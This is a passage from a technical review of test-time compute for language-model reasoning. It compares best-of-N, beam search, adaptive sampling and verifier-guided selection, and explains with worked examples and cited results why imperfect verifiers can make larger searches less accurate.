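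The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar solutions, which a PRM scores less accurately. That can't be the whole reason, because the Qwen PRMs also learned from other models' solutions and still guided Llama well. The researchers suggest that a PRM's base model may also matter. PRMs that judged individual steps better also produced more accurate searches, which supports using step benchmarks to shortlist PRMs, although seven PRMs is a small sample.

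The best method also changed with the size of the generator:

| Generator | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | Divided beam search | Divided beam search | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Diverse verifier tree search divides beam search into groups of candidates that do not compete with one another. Liu and colleagues reason that a small model needs help with individual steps, while a large model seldom does. This might also explain why tree search failed to beat best-of-8 when Cinquin and colleagues tested it with a 7B generator specialised in mathematics.

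Snell and colleagues cite the study as an independent reproduction of their main findings. It confirms that the best method depends on difficulty, and for small generators it also finds that best-of-N works better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. But a rule learned on one generator can't be carried over to another. A developer who changes the generator or the PRM has to measure again which method works best at each difficulty.

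The paper is best known for its claim that a 1B model can beat a 405B model on MATH500, though the larger model had only one attempt. Every PRM in the study also has more parameters than the 1B generator, so scoring a solution takes more computation than writing it. The result shows that a weak generator's samples often contain a right answer that a good PRM can find. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, coverage rose a lot with the compute budget, but accuracy improved only moderately.

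### Setting the number of samples for each problem

The compute-optimal formula fixes N and varies the method. Park and colleagues do the reverse, and set N separately for each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed to include a right answer with probability C is:

- N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

With C = 0.99, a problem with p = 0.5 needs 7 attempts, and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. If a PRM overestimates p as 0.5 when it is actually 0.1, the program stops after 7 attempts, and the chance that any of them is right is only 52%.

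PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, so the researchers retrained the last layer of a PRM to predict measured success rates. To measure these rates, they took 500 MATH training problems, had each generator continue its partial solutions many times, and counted the right answers. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate instead of a single value. The program uses the 10% quantile, a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed about nine times in ten. It then generates N solutions, up to 64, and the original PRM picks one.

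The table shows some of the results. The last column is the average number of samples the calibrated version used.

| Generator and test set | One attempt | Always 64 | Adaptive, original PRM | Adaptive, calibrated PRM | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |
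| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024–25 | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 62 |

The method doesn't work without calibration. The PRM has only the question as input at this point, and its uncalibrated scores were so high that the program drew about one sample per question with every generator. With calibration, two 7B models kept most of the benefit of 64 samples on MATH500 while using less than a third as many.

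On AIME, the adaptive version saves only 4% of the samples, because nearly every problem looks hard enough to need the full 64. The drop in accuracy from 26.7% to 18.0% is probably mostly noise, since the sample counts are so close and the set has only 60 problems. Another generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 11.7% to 18.9% on the same problems.

An adaptive beam search generates fewer continuations when the surviving partial solutions already look promising. On MATH500, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 70.2% with a fixed-width beam search and 85.4% with an adaptive one that generated 40% as much text. Best-of-64 scored 82.4%, so the fixed search was hurting accuracy, and much of the gain came from searching less. With Llama-3.2-1B, a far weaker model, the adaptive search reduced generation by only 1% and scored about the same as the fixed one.

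The formula also gives the most samples to the problems the model is least likely to solve. Llama-3.2-1B used the full 64 samples on every AIME problem and answered 1.7% of them correctly. Park and colleagues note that a system could instead decline such problems or pass them to a stronger model. This fits the earlier finding that no method helped PaLM 2 much on the hardest fifth of problems.

### Predicting what more samples will bring

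A pilot can also be used to predict how much the best score will improve with further sampling. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, base this prediction on the pilot's highest scores, because the best of many samples comes from the upper tail of the score distribution and the shape of the rest hardly matters.

They assume that this tail follows a normal curve, and they found a close fit in the examples they checked. The program takes the top 10% of the pilot's scores and works out which normal curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, would have produced them. The prediction is:

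- expected best score from N samples = μ + σ × E(N)

E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. Suppose one partial solution has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.5, and another has μ = 0.6 and σ = 1.0. With 10 completions, the expected best score is 1.77 for the first and 2.14 for the second. With 100, the scores are 2.25 and 3.11, so the budget is better spent on the second in both cases. An ordinary value function would rank the first higher because it estimates the average outcome.

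In the first round of the search built on this idea, the generator writes several 100-token openings and completes each one many times. In the second, the program predicts the best score each opening could reach and uses the rest of the budget on the most promising. With a budget of 1,000 samples, the first round uses half, on seven or eight openings with about 66 completions each. The same predictions could also divide a budget among problems, by giving more samples to those whose best score should rise most.

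On AIME 2024 with a 1B generator and 1,000 samples, the sum of the best scores was 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-N. At 500 samples, choosing openings by their predicted best score also beat choosing them by their average score, 91.2 to 61.5.

These figures are verifier scores, however, and the main results do not report accuracy. A search that finds higher scores may only be finding more solutions that the verifier overrates, as beam search did on PaLM 2's easy problems. The verifier was also an ORM for finished solutions, so the results do not test PRM scores for partial ones. The top 10% of 66 scores is only six or seven numbers, a small sample for estimating a spread. The paper also gives inconsistent best-of-N totals for its 7B generator on AIME 2024, with 247.1 in one passage and 337.9 in another.

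### Paying for solutions or for checks

For verifiers that write out their checks, Singhi and colleagues measure the cost of S solutions with V checks each as:

- cost = S × (1 + λV)

Here λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, and the generator and verifier are the same size. For their fine-tuned verifier, λ was 2. A budget equal to 135 solutions would then pay for any of these:

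| Checks per solution | Solutions |
|---|---|
| 0 (majority voting) | 135 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 13 | 5 |

A system that generates too few solutions may not produce a correct one, and it may fail to identify a correct one if it checks each solution too few times. One study tested up to 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. As total compute C grew, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

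This applies only once the budget is large enough for written checks to beat voting, and that point varied widely. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that checked its own solutions to AIME 2025 problems, matched voting with 4 times the compute and gained 2.5% with 16 times. Llama-3.3-70B needed 256 times as much to gain 2.5% on science questions. Fine-tuning also helped, as a fine-tuned verifier reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute.

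Averages over a test set again hide differences in difficulty. Written checks helped most on hard problems, so generating the same number for every problem seems wasteful. A system could count the votes first and generate checks only when the leading answers have similar vote totals, though Singhi and colleagues did not test this.

A PRM that scores in a single pass gives the same scores every time it reads a solution, so the developer chooses the size of the PRM rather than the number of checks. A PRM as large as the generator roughly doubles the computation for each solution. At a fixed compute budget, it therefore helps only if using it gives better accuracy than voting over about twice as many solutions without it.

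## Measuring when a wider search lowers accuracy

With an imperfect verifier, extra compute can make answers worse, although rules for dividing a compute budget usually assume that it is at worst wasted. A developer can detect the decline only by comparing results at several budgets. The invented figures below give the percentage of problems solved by plain sampling and by three guided methods.

| Solutions per problem | Plain sampling | Method A | Method B | Method C |
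|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 4 | 48 | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| 16 | 64 | 57 | 58 | 62 |
| 64 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 68 |

Method A's accuracy levels off, with no gain from 16 to 64 solutions. Method B's accuracy falls, so it would give better answers with a smaller budget. Method C keeps improving, but more slowly than plain sampling, which overtakes it somewhere between 4 and 16 solutions. All three are less accurate than plain sampling at 64 solutions, so a comparison at that budget alone would not show these different trends.

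The choice of measure matters too. Coverage cannot fall when plain sampling adds more solutions. The accuracy of the one answer a program returns can fall, because it is a product:

- accuracy = coverage × selection rate

The selection rate is the share of covered problems on which the program returns a correct solution. If coverage rises from 80% to 90% while the selection rate drops from 75% to 60%, accuracy falls from 60% to 54%.

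### A peak at 400 solutions

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that best-of-N accuracy with their trained verifier peaked at 400 solutions per problem, then fell. They suggest that the risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighs the benefit of sampling more solutions.

Five solutions are enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose the verifier scores them 0.98, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.20, and only those scored 0.90 and 0.85 are correct. A program draws some of the five at random and returns the highest-scoring one it drew.

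| Solutions drawn | Coverage | Accuracy | Average score of the returned solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 100% | 20% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0.98 |

At first, drawing more solutions helps the program avoid the two weak ones. After that, it mainly makes the overrated solution more likely to turn up. True accuracy then falls while the verifier's score for the selected solution keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Someone looking only at the last column would think the system was still improving.

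Cobbe and colleagues also tried choosing the answer by a vote among the highest-ranked solutions. With 100 solutions, the vote worked best when it included the top three to five, and with 3,200, when it included about the top 30. In the pool of five, a vote among the top three would return the right answer by two votes to one.

That verifier ranked finished solutions, but a wider search can also lower accuracy when a PRM scores each step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* tested beam search with a 1.5B generator and a 7B PRM. The search kept N partial solutions, generated N continuations of each, and ranked them by the product of their step scores, with N from 1 to 8. On MATH, the source of the PRM's training problems, beam search remained competitive as N grew. Its accuracy began to fall at about N = 5 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and at about N = 3 on ScienceQA, a set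 of multiple-choice science questions. Each curve is based on only 100 questions, so chance alone could move a single point by 5 percentage points.

The same paper gives firmer evidence in a larger test on 500 ScienceQA questions, where this search with N = 5 scored 44.8% and a single unguided attempt scored 56.0%. Choosing the final answer by a vote among the finished candidates raised the search's score to 62.1%. The search had reached many right answers, and most of the loss came from using the PRM's scores to choose the final one. Even with the vote, the search did slightly worse than a vote over 25 plain samples, which scored 63.4%. Ranking by a learned estimate of eventual success, with no vote, scored 64.8%, so the drop in accuracy depended on the scoring method as well as the width of the search.

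### When plain sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied the slower rise of Method C in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned two 7B models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, as generators for GSM8K and MATH. They guided the beam search with two kinds of verifier, a value model trained on final answers and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd. At each step, the search generated eight candidates for every path it would keep.

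Guided search had higher coverage than plain sampling on both problem sets with one finished path, but lower coverage with 32. On GSM8K, the PRM-guided search was more than 20 points ahead with one path and about 5 points behind with 32. On MATH, plain sampling caught up with the value-guided search at only four paths and led it by about 20 points at 32. The table gives the change in coverage, in percentage points, from replacing plain sampling with guided search on MATH, with DeepSeekMath as the generator.

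| MATH difficulty level | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Guidance therefore reduced coverage most on harder problems, where search is supposed to be most useful. With 32 paths, the PRM did worse than the value model at every level, possibly because of its training data, Math-Shepherd. Yu and colleagues found that dataset noisy, with some step labels missing, and Liu and colleagues also got poor search results from a PRM trained on it.

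Leaving level 5 out of the training data increased the value model's deficit on that level from 23.9 to 32.8 points, but increased the PRM's only from 37.8 to 39.1. The generator had not trained on level 5 in this test either, so the verifier may not be the only cause of the extra loss.

These are differences in coverage, which matters most when a program can recognise a right answer, as in formal proof or code with good tests. A system that has to choose one answer by itself could still do better with guided search. If 20 of a search's 32 paths are right, but only one of 32 plain samples is, both methods cover the problem, but a vote would probably succeed only with the search's paths.

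The comparison also favours guided search because it matches the methods by number of finished paths instead of by compute. Guided search writes eight candidates for each path it keeps, which takes about as much text as eight complete solutions. Plain sampling could use the same amount of text to make eight attempts for each guided path, or 256 attempts for 32 paths. On MATH, four plain attempts already covered about as many problems as four value-guided paths. Matching by text would shrink or reverse guided search's early lead and increase its later deficit.

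### Right paths that the search discarded

To find out why guided search fell behind, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step and never reached a right answer. They completed each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion gave the right answer. They counted a failed search as a generation failure if no candidate at some step was valid, and as a selection failure if valid candidates existed but the search kept none of them. Selection failures made up 77% to 89% of the total, depending on the generator and the problem set. The researchers ran this analysis only for the value model and assumed that the PRM would fail in similar ways.

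That range is probably less exact than it looks. As written, the two definitions overlap, because a search that discards its last valid path will have no valid candidates at later steps. The test for validity is also easy to pass. On MATH, 64 candidates with 16 continuations each give 1,024 attempts per step. If every candidate had only a 0.1% chance of success, at least one attempt would still succeed 64% of the time. The failure would then usually be attributed to the search discarding a "valid" candidate that was no better than the ones it kept.

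A further test covered only the first step, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the rate at which the verifiers kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping more paths narrowed the gap between the verifiers and perfect selection, but a gap remained even with 16 paths. In full searches that kept eight paths, generating more candidates per path did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

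Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first draws candidate paths at random, giving a candidate with score v a weight of exp(v/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidates score 0.9 and 0.5, the first is 55 times as likely to be drawn at T = 0.1, but only 1.04 times as likely at T = 10. The second remedy finishes each candidate once, scores the result with the same verifier, and mixes that score with the original one.

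| Change in how often a valid path survived, in points | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, T = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random selection, T = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One continuation, equal mix of scores | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One continuation, its score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

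Selection at T = 10 barely uses the verifier, yet on MATH it kept a valid path more often than choosing the eight highest scores did. One possible reason is that the top eight resemble one another and fail together, while a random eight are more varied. These figures measure only how often at least one valid path survives a selection. Yu and colleagues did not report how many problems a complete search would solve with either remedy. Nearly random selection also makes guided search close to plain sampling, so its success here mostly reflects the verifier's weakness.

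### Larger pools with more careful checking

Accuracy doesn't always fall as the pool of solutions grows. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. A solution's score was the share of checks it passed. If the top three solutions scored within 5% of one another but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

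The table shows the number of problems solved. Flash is a smaller, cheaper Gemini model. The last row shows how many problems perfect selection could have solved with the same 200 solutions.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority voting, 200 solutions | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
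| Majority voting, 1,000 solutions | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 solutions, checked by Pro | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| 200 solutions, checked by Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
| Perfect selection from 200 | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

Adding 800 more solutions barely improved voting. Selection by self-checking kept improving as the pool grew towards 200 solutions, and improved most when the number of checks per solution also grew.

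Zhao and colleagues also measured the selection rate, counting only questions that had at least one right solution and that voting had not already answered correctly. They expected this rate to fall as the pool grew, because the verifier would have more wrong solutions to reject, but it rose. They call this effect implicit scaling and attribute it to differences in how clearly right solutions are argued, since a larger pool is more likely to include one that is easy to verify. The result depends on choosing the questions afresh for each pool size, as the paper's definition implies, because with a fixed list of questions, higher coverage alone could raise the rate.

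Careful checking found the right answer to one AIME problem, 601, even though only one of the 200 solutions reached it. That solution scored 0.98, while the best-scoring wrong answer got 0.76 and a wrong answer that appeared 124 times scored no more than 0.36. A verifier that gave all of these solutions scores near 1 could not have found the right one. On MATH, where the top three solutions averaged nearly 0.90, self-checking without the paired comparisons solved 457 problems, three fewer than voting, and adding the comparisons raised the total to 467.

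The method also needs a good enough checker. When Flash did the checking, the method lost most of its advantage over voting on LiveBench Math and did worse than voting on MATH. Self-checking also scored lower than voting, 22.7% to 25.0%, on one group of LiveBench problems, in which the model must put missing formulas back into a proof in the right order. Answers to these problems don't fit the theorem format.

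This result doesn't contradict the earlier drops in accuracy. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was still rising at 200 solutions, so we can't tell from a pool of 200 whether careful checking prevents a later drop or only delays it. Zhao and colleagues checked only finished solutions, which avoids the risks of pruning. Each score in the table comes from a single run because the full procedure took about 130 million output tokens per AIME problem, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks cut the cost to about $200.

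### Finding the cause on a new system

A developer can find out which of these patterns applies by testing on held-out problems with known answers. For best-of-N, one large pool of solutions per problem is enough. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses this design with 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions. It ranks the same solutions with verifiers of decreasing quality and plots the results against coverage.

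No repeated sampling is needed to draw the curves. Let M be the size of the pool, c the number of right solutions in it and n the budget being tested. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If no scores are tied, then:

- coverage = 1 − C(M − c, n) / C(M, n)
- chance that best-of-n returns the solution ranked r = C(M − r, n − 1) / C(M, n)

Adding up the second quantity over the correct solutions gives the accuracy at budget n. Multiplying it by each solution's score and adding up the results over all solutions gives the average score of the returned solution. The five-solution table above comes from these formulas. The pool should be several times larger than the largest budget tested, because when n equals the pool size M, there is only one possible draw.

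A stepwise search has to be rerun at each width because the width changes which paths survive. The test should include a width of one. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) found that beam search guided by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, gave no benefit at any width they tried.

The developer then plots coverage, accuracy and the average verifier score against the budget.

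| Coverage | Accuracy | Score of the returned solution | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Level | Level or rising | The generator is producing few right solutions to new problems |
| Rising | Level | Rising | The verifier is missing most of the newly available right solutions |
| Rising | Falling | Rising | Over-optimisation |
| Below that of plain sampling with equal compute | Any | Any | The search may be pruning right solutions |

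An apparent fall in accuracy may be noise, so the comparison should use the same problems at both budgets. Suppose that going from 64 to 256 solutions on 200 problems turns 14 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. The net loss is 10 problems, or 5 percentage points. Its standard error is about √18, or 4.2 problems, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should also confirm the best budget on problems that were not used to choose it, because the highest measured accuracy tends to be partly luck.

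The developer can then sort a stepwise search's failures by cause, provided the search saved the candidates it deleted. The developer completes each kept and deleted candidate several times and looks for the first step at which no valid path survived. If no candidate at that step was valid, the generator never produced the right solution, and a better generator or more samples might help. If a valid candidate existed, the search discarded it, and a better verifier or less pruning might help. Requiring two or three successful continuations before calling a candidate valid would reduce the false blame in Yu and colleagues' analysis, but it would also miss some paths that rarely succeed. In a third group of failures, the search completes a correct solution but returns a different one, as beam search often did on ScienceQA. Changing the final selection rule can fix these failures without changing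 the search.

It is also useful to record the step at which each discard happens. Joo and Klabjan (2026) argue in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that dead ends become more likely to receive spuriously high scores as a solution grows longer. If most discards happen late, that explanation is worth investigating, while early discards suggest that the search should wait longer before pruning.

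Finally, someone has to read the highest-scoring wrong solutions, preferably next to a right solution that the verifier ranked lower. This can reveal a shared flaw that the curves don't show, such as the repetitive or very short solutions that Snell and colleagues found, or an error in the answer key or grading program. When Zhao and colleagues checked their automatic grader by hand, they found seven mistakes in the 200 self-checked answers on LiveBench Math. Three right answers were marked wrong and four wrong answers were marked right, so the total was off by one, but a developer reading the failures would have found three right answers among them.

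## Why more candidates can favour wrong solutions

Whether a larger pool raises or lowers accuracy depends on how many of the solutions with the highest scores are right.

### The ceiling for an accept-or-reject verifier

Some verifiers, such as a suite of unit tests, only accept or reject a solution. Suppose a program draws N solutions and returns a random one from those the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. Let a be the chance that a draw is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted. Then:

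- success after N draws = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the chance that an accepted solution is correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N solutions. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a/s, a limit that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* calls the precision ceiling.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, the share of candidates that are both correct and accepted (a) is 0.18, and the share accepted overall (s) is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the ceiling, a/s, is 69%. If the generator is right 2% of the time, a is 0.018, s is 0.018 + 0.098 = 0.116, and the ceiling is 16%.

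| Draws | Coverage, 20% generator | Success, 20% generator | Coverage, 2% generator | Success, 2% generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 28% | 13% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 69% | 73% | 16% |

On hard problems, false acceptances lower the ceiling more than false rejections do, because almost all the candidates are wrong. In the 2% case, accepting every correct solution would raise the ceiling only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

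Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a program that draws solutions one at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts. It needs 1/s draws on average, or 3.8 and 8.6 in the two cases, and has the same ceiling. The improvement over a single random draw depends on Youden's index J, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. With p for the generator's success rate:

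- ceiling − p = p(1 − p)J / s

If J is 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, and no number of draws helps.

Checking each solution several times and taking the majority verdict can raise or lower the ceiling. Suppose one-sixth of the wrong solutions each have a 60% chance of passing any given check, and the rest never pass. A single check then accepts 10% of wrong solutions, as before. With many checks, the majority accepts nearly all of that sixth, so the false acceptance rate rises to about 17%. The true acceptance rate rises only from 90% to about 100%, so the ceiling for the 20% generator drops from 69% to 60%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found real cases of this on MATH500 but not on GPQA. On MATH500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

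### When another attempt stops paying

Success in the formula above never falls as N grows, but a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* using HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its standard unit tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ test suite to decide which programs were really correct. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

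These false positives made up a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs, which limits how far sampling can compensate for a weak model. If only 70% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, sampling more programs won't let it match a model that is right on 80% of single attempts. For this reason, several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

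The researchers then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, 0 to each task with no accepted program, and a chosen penalty to each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even with no penalty for computation.

Extra attempts lose value because the easy tasks are finished first. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these values give:

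| Attempt | Tasks without an accepted program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 |

From the third attempt on, a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, and if it does twice as much harm, after one. Accuracy keeps rising with more attempts, from 56% towards 72%, but the share of tasks with a wrong program also rises, from 11% towards 28%.

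The decline was much steeper for some generators than for others. The share of false positives rose sharply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They used tests written by people. Tests written by a model might reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

### A rare error with the highest score

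Accuracy itself can fall when the program returns the solution with the highest score. Suppose 60% of a generator's solutions to a problem are correct and 39% contain ordinary errors that the verifier scores lower. The other 1% contain an error that the verifier misses, and they score higher than the correct solutions. Best-of-N returns a correct solution if the pool contains none of the overrated solutions and doesn't consist entirely of ordinary errors:

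- accuracy = 0.99ᴺ − 0.39ᴺ

| Solutions | Coverage | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 97% | 94% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 85% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 53% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 8% |

Best-of-N accuracy peaks at five solutions. With 256, it is far less accurate than a single attempt, while majority voting would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

This verifier would look excellent on most tests. Only 1 in 40 wrong solutions is overrated, so for a random pair of one correct and one wrong solution, the correct one scores higher 97.5% of the time. But best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution in the whole pool, which will be an overrated one if the pool contains any.

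A test with small pools can miss such an error. If the overrated solutions made up 0.1% of samples instead of 1%, accuracy would be 94% with 64 solutions but 36% with 1,024. On a real benchmark, average accuracy would fall less steeply than in the table, because only some problems would have this kind of error.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the general rule that, as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest possible score. That share is 0 in this example. For an accept-or-reject verifier, the highest score is "accepted" and the share is a/s, so accuracy levels off at a/s. A PRM that gives many steps the maximum score, like the one Jeong and colleagues used, falls between these two cases.

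In principle, a developer could measure this share in a pilot and predict how best-of-N will behave with a larger pool, but they would need to compare scores within each problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, easier tasks tended to get higher scores. Pooling all the tasks therefore overstated how well the verifier separated right from wrong solutions within a task, giving a ranking accuracy of 79% instead of 75%. Even with this corrected, the paper's forecasts for best-of-N were no better than those from fitting a curve to the pilot results.

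### A limit derived from random noise

The example above assumes a particular flaw in the verifier. Dalal and colleagues argue that ordinary random noise is enough to make a wide search harmful. In their model, each candidate's score is its true quality plus Gaussian noise (noise that follows a normal curve), with the same spread σ for every candidate. One of the n candidates is correct, and its quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. Let d = Δ/σ, the quality gap measured in noise widths. The derivation has three steps:

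1. The correct candidate's average score is Δ above the average for wrong candidates.
2. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores is, on average, about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) above that same level, because taking the highest score picks out the luckiest noise.
3. These two amounts are equal when n = 1 + exp(d²/2).

With more candidates than this, the highest score among the wrong solutions is, on average, higher than the correct solution's score. The researchers' beam search of width k keeps k partial solutions and writes k continuations of each, so the number of candidates, n, is k².

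| Quality gap d | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

A slightly better verifier therefore allows a much wider search. The approximation in step 2 is rough for small pools, though. The highest of 15 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.74, while the formula gives 2.33. For d = 2, the averages cross at about 28 candidates instead of 8.

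The team tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. They guided the search with either a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd or the generator's own perplexity.

| Generator | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 59.7% | 54.3% |
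| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 38.5% |

The PRM improved accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Perplexity gave no notable improvement, and its two declines could be chance. If we treat the results at the two widths as independent, both declines are less than 1.5 standard errors, while the PRM's gains are about two standard errors. The baseline is also a single attempt, whereas a search of width 4 generates 16 candidates at every step.

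These results are consistent with the formula but barely test it, because the team didn't measure d for either scorer. Because search still helped at width 4, they inferred that the PRM's d was at least about 2.33. They tested no wider beams, since one subject with one random seed at width 4 took about a week on an A100 processor. The experiment never reached a width at which the formula predicts that the PRM should start to do harm.

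### Which errors make accuracy fall

The derivation has a gap, because the highest wrong score can exceed the correct one on average even when picking the highest-scoring candidate still beats picking at random. If d were 0, all n candidates would be equally likely to score highest, so the top one would be correct with probability 1/n, the same as a random pick. Any positive d improves on that. With d = 1 and ten candidates, the correct one scores highest about 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick, although the formula limits the pool to only 2.6 candidates.

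The model also assumes exactly one correct candidate however large the pool is, so every added candidate is wrong. A real generator adds right and wrong solutions in the same proportion as before. Let p be the share that are correct and z a solution's score, measured in noise widths above the average for wrong solutions. With equal Gaussian noise, the odds that this solution is correct are:

- odds = p/(1 − p) × exp(dz − d²/2)

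For p = 0.1 and d = 1, a solution with z = 2 is correct 33% of the time, rising to 79% at z = 4 and 96% at z = 6. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, so best-of-N becomes more accurate with every added solution and approaches 100%, though very slowly. Dalal and colleagues call their limit conservative and say that search may keep helping beyond it. But noise of this kind cannot explain a real drop in accuracy as the pool grows.

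For accuracy to fall, the highest scores must be less reliable than somewhat lower ones. Whether they are depends on the shape of the verifier's errors:

| Verifier's errors | Accuracy of best-of-N as the pool grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, same for right and wrong solutions | Approaches 100% |
| Exponential tails, same for both | Levels off above single-attempt accuracy |
| Heavy tails, same for both | Rises, then falls back to single-attempt accuracy |
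| Largest errors mostly on wrong solutions | Can fall below single-attempt accuracy |

An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. With such errors, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, because it most likely comes from an extreme error, which can happen to any solution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result of this kind for selecting solutions above a rising score threshold. If the error is independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of the selected solutions falls back to the average for all the generator's solutions. If the error's tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

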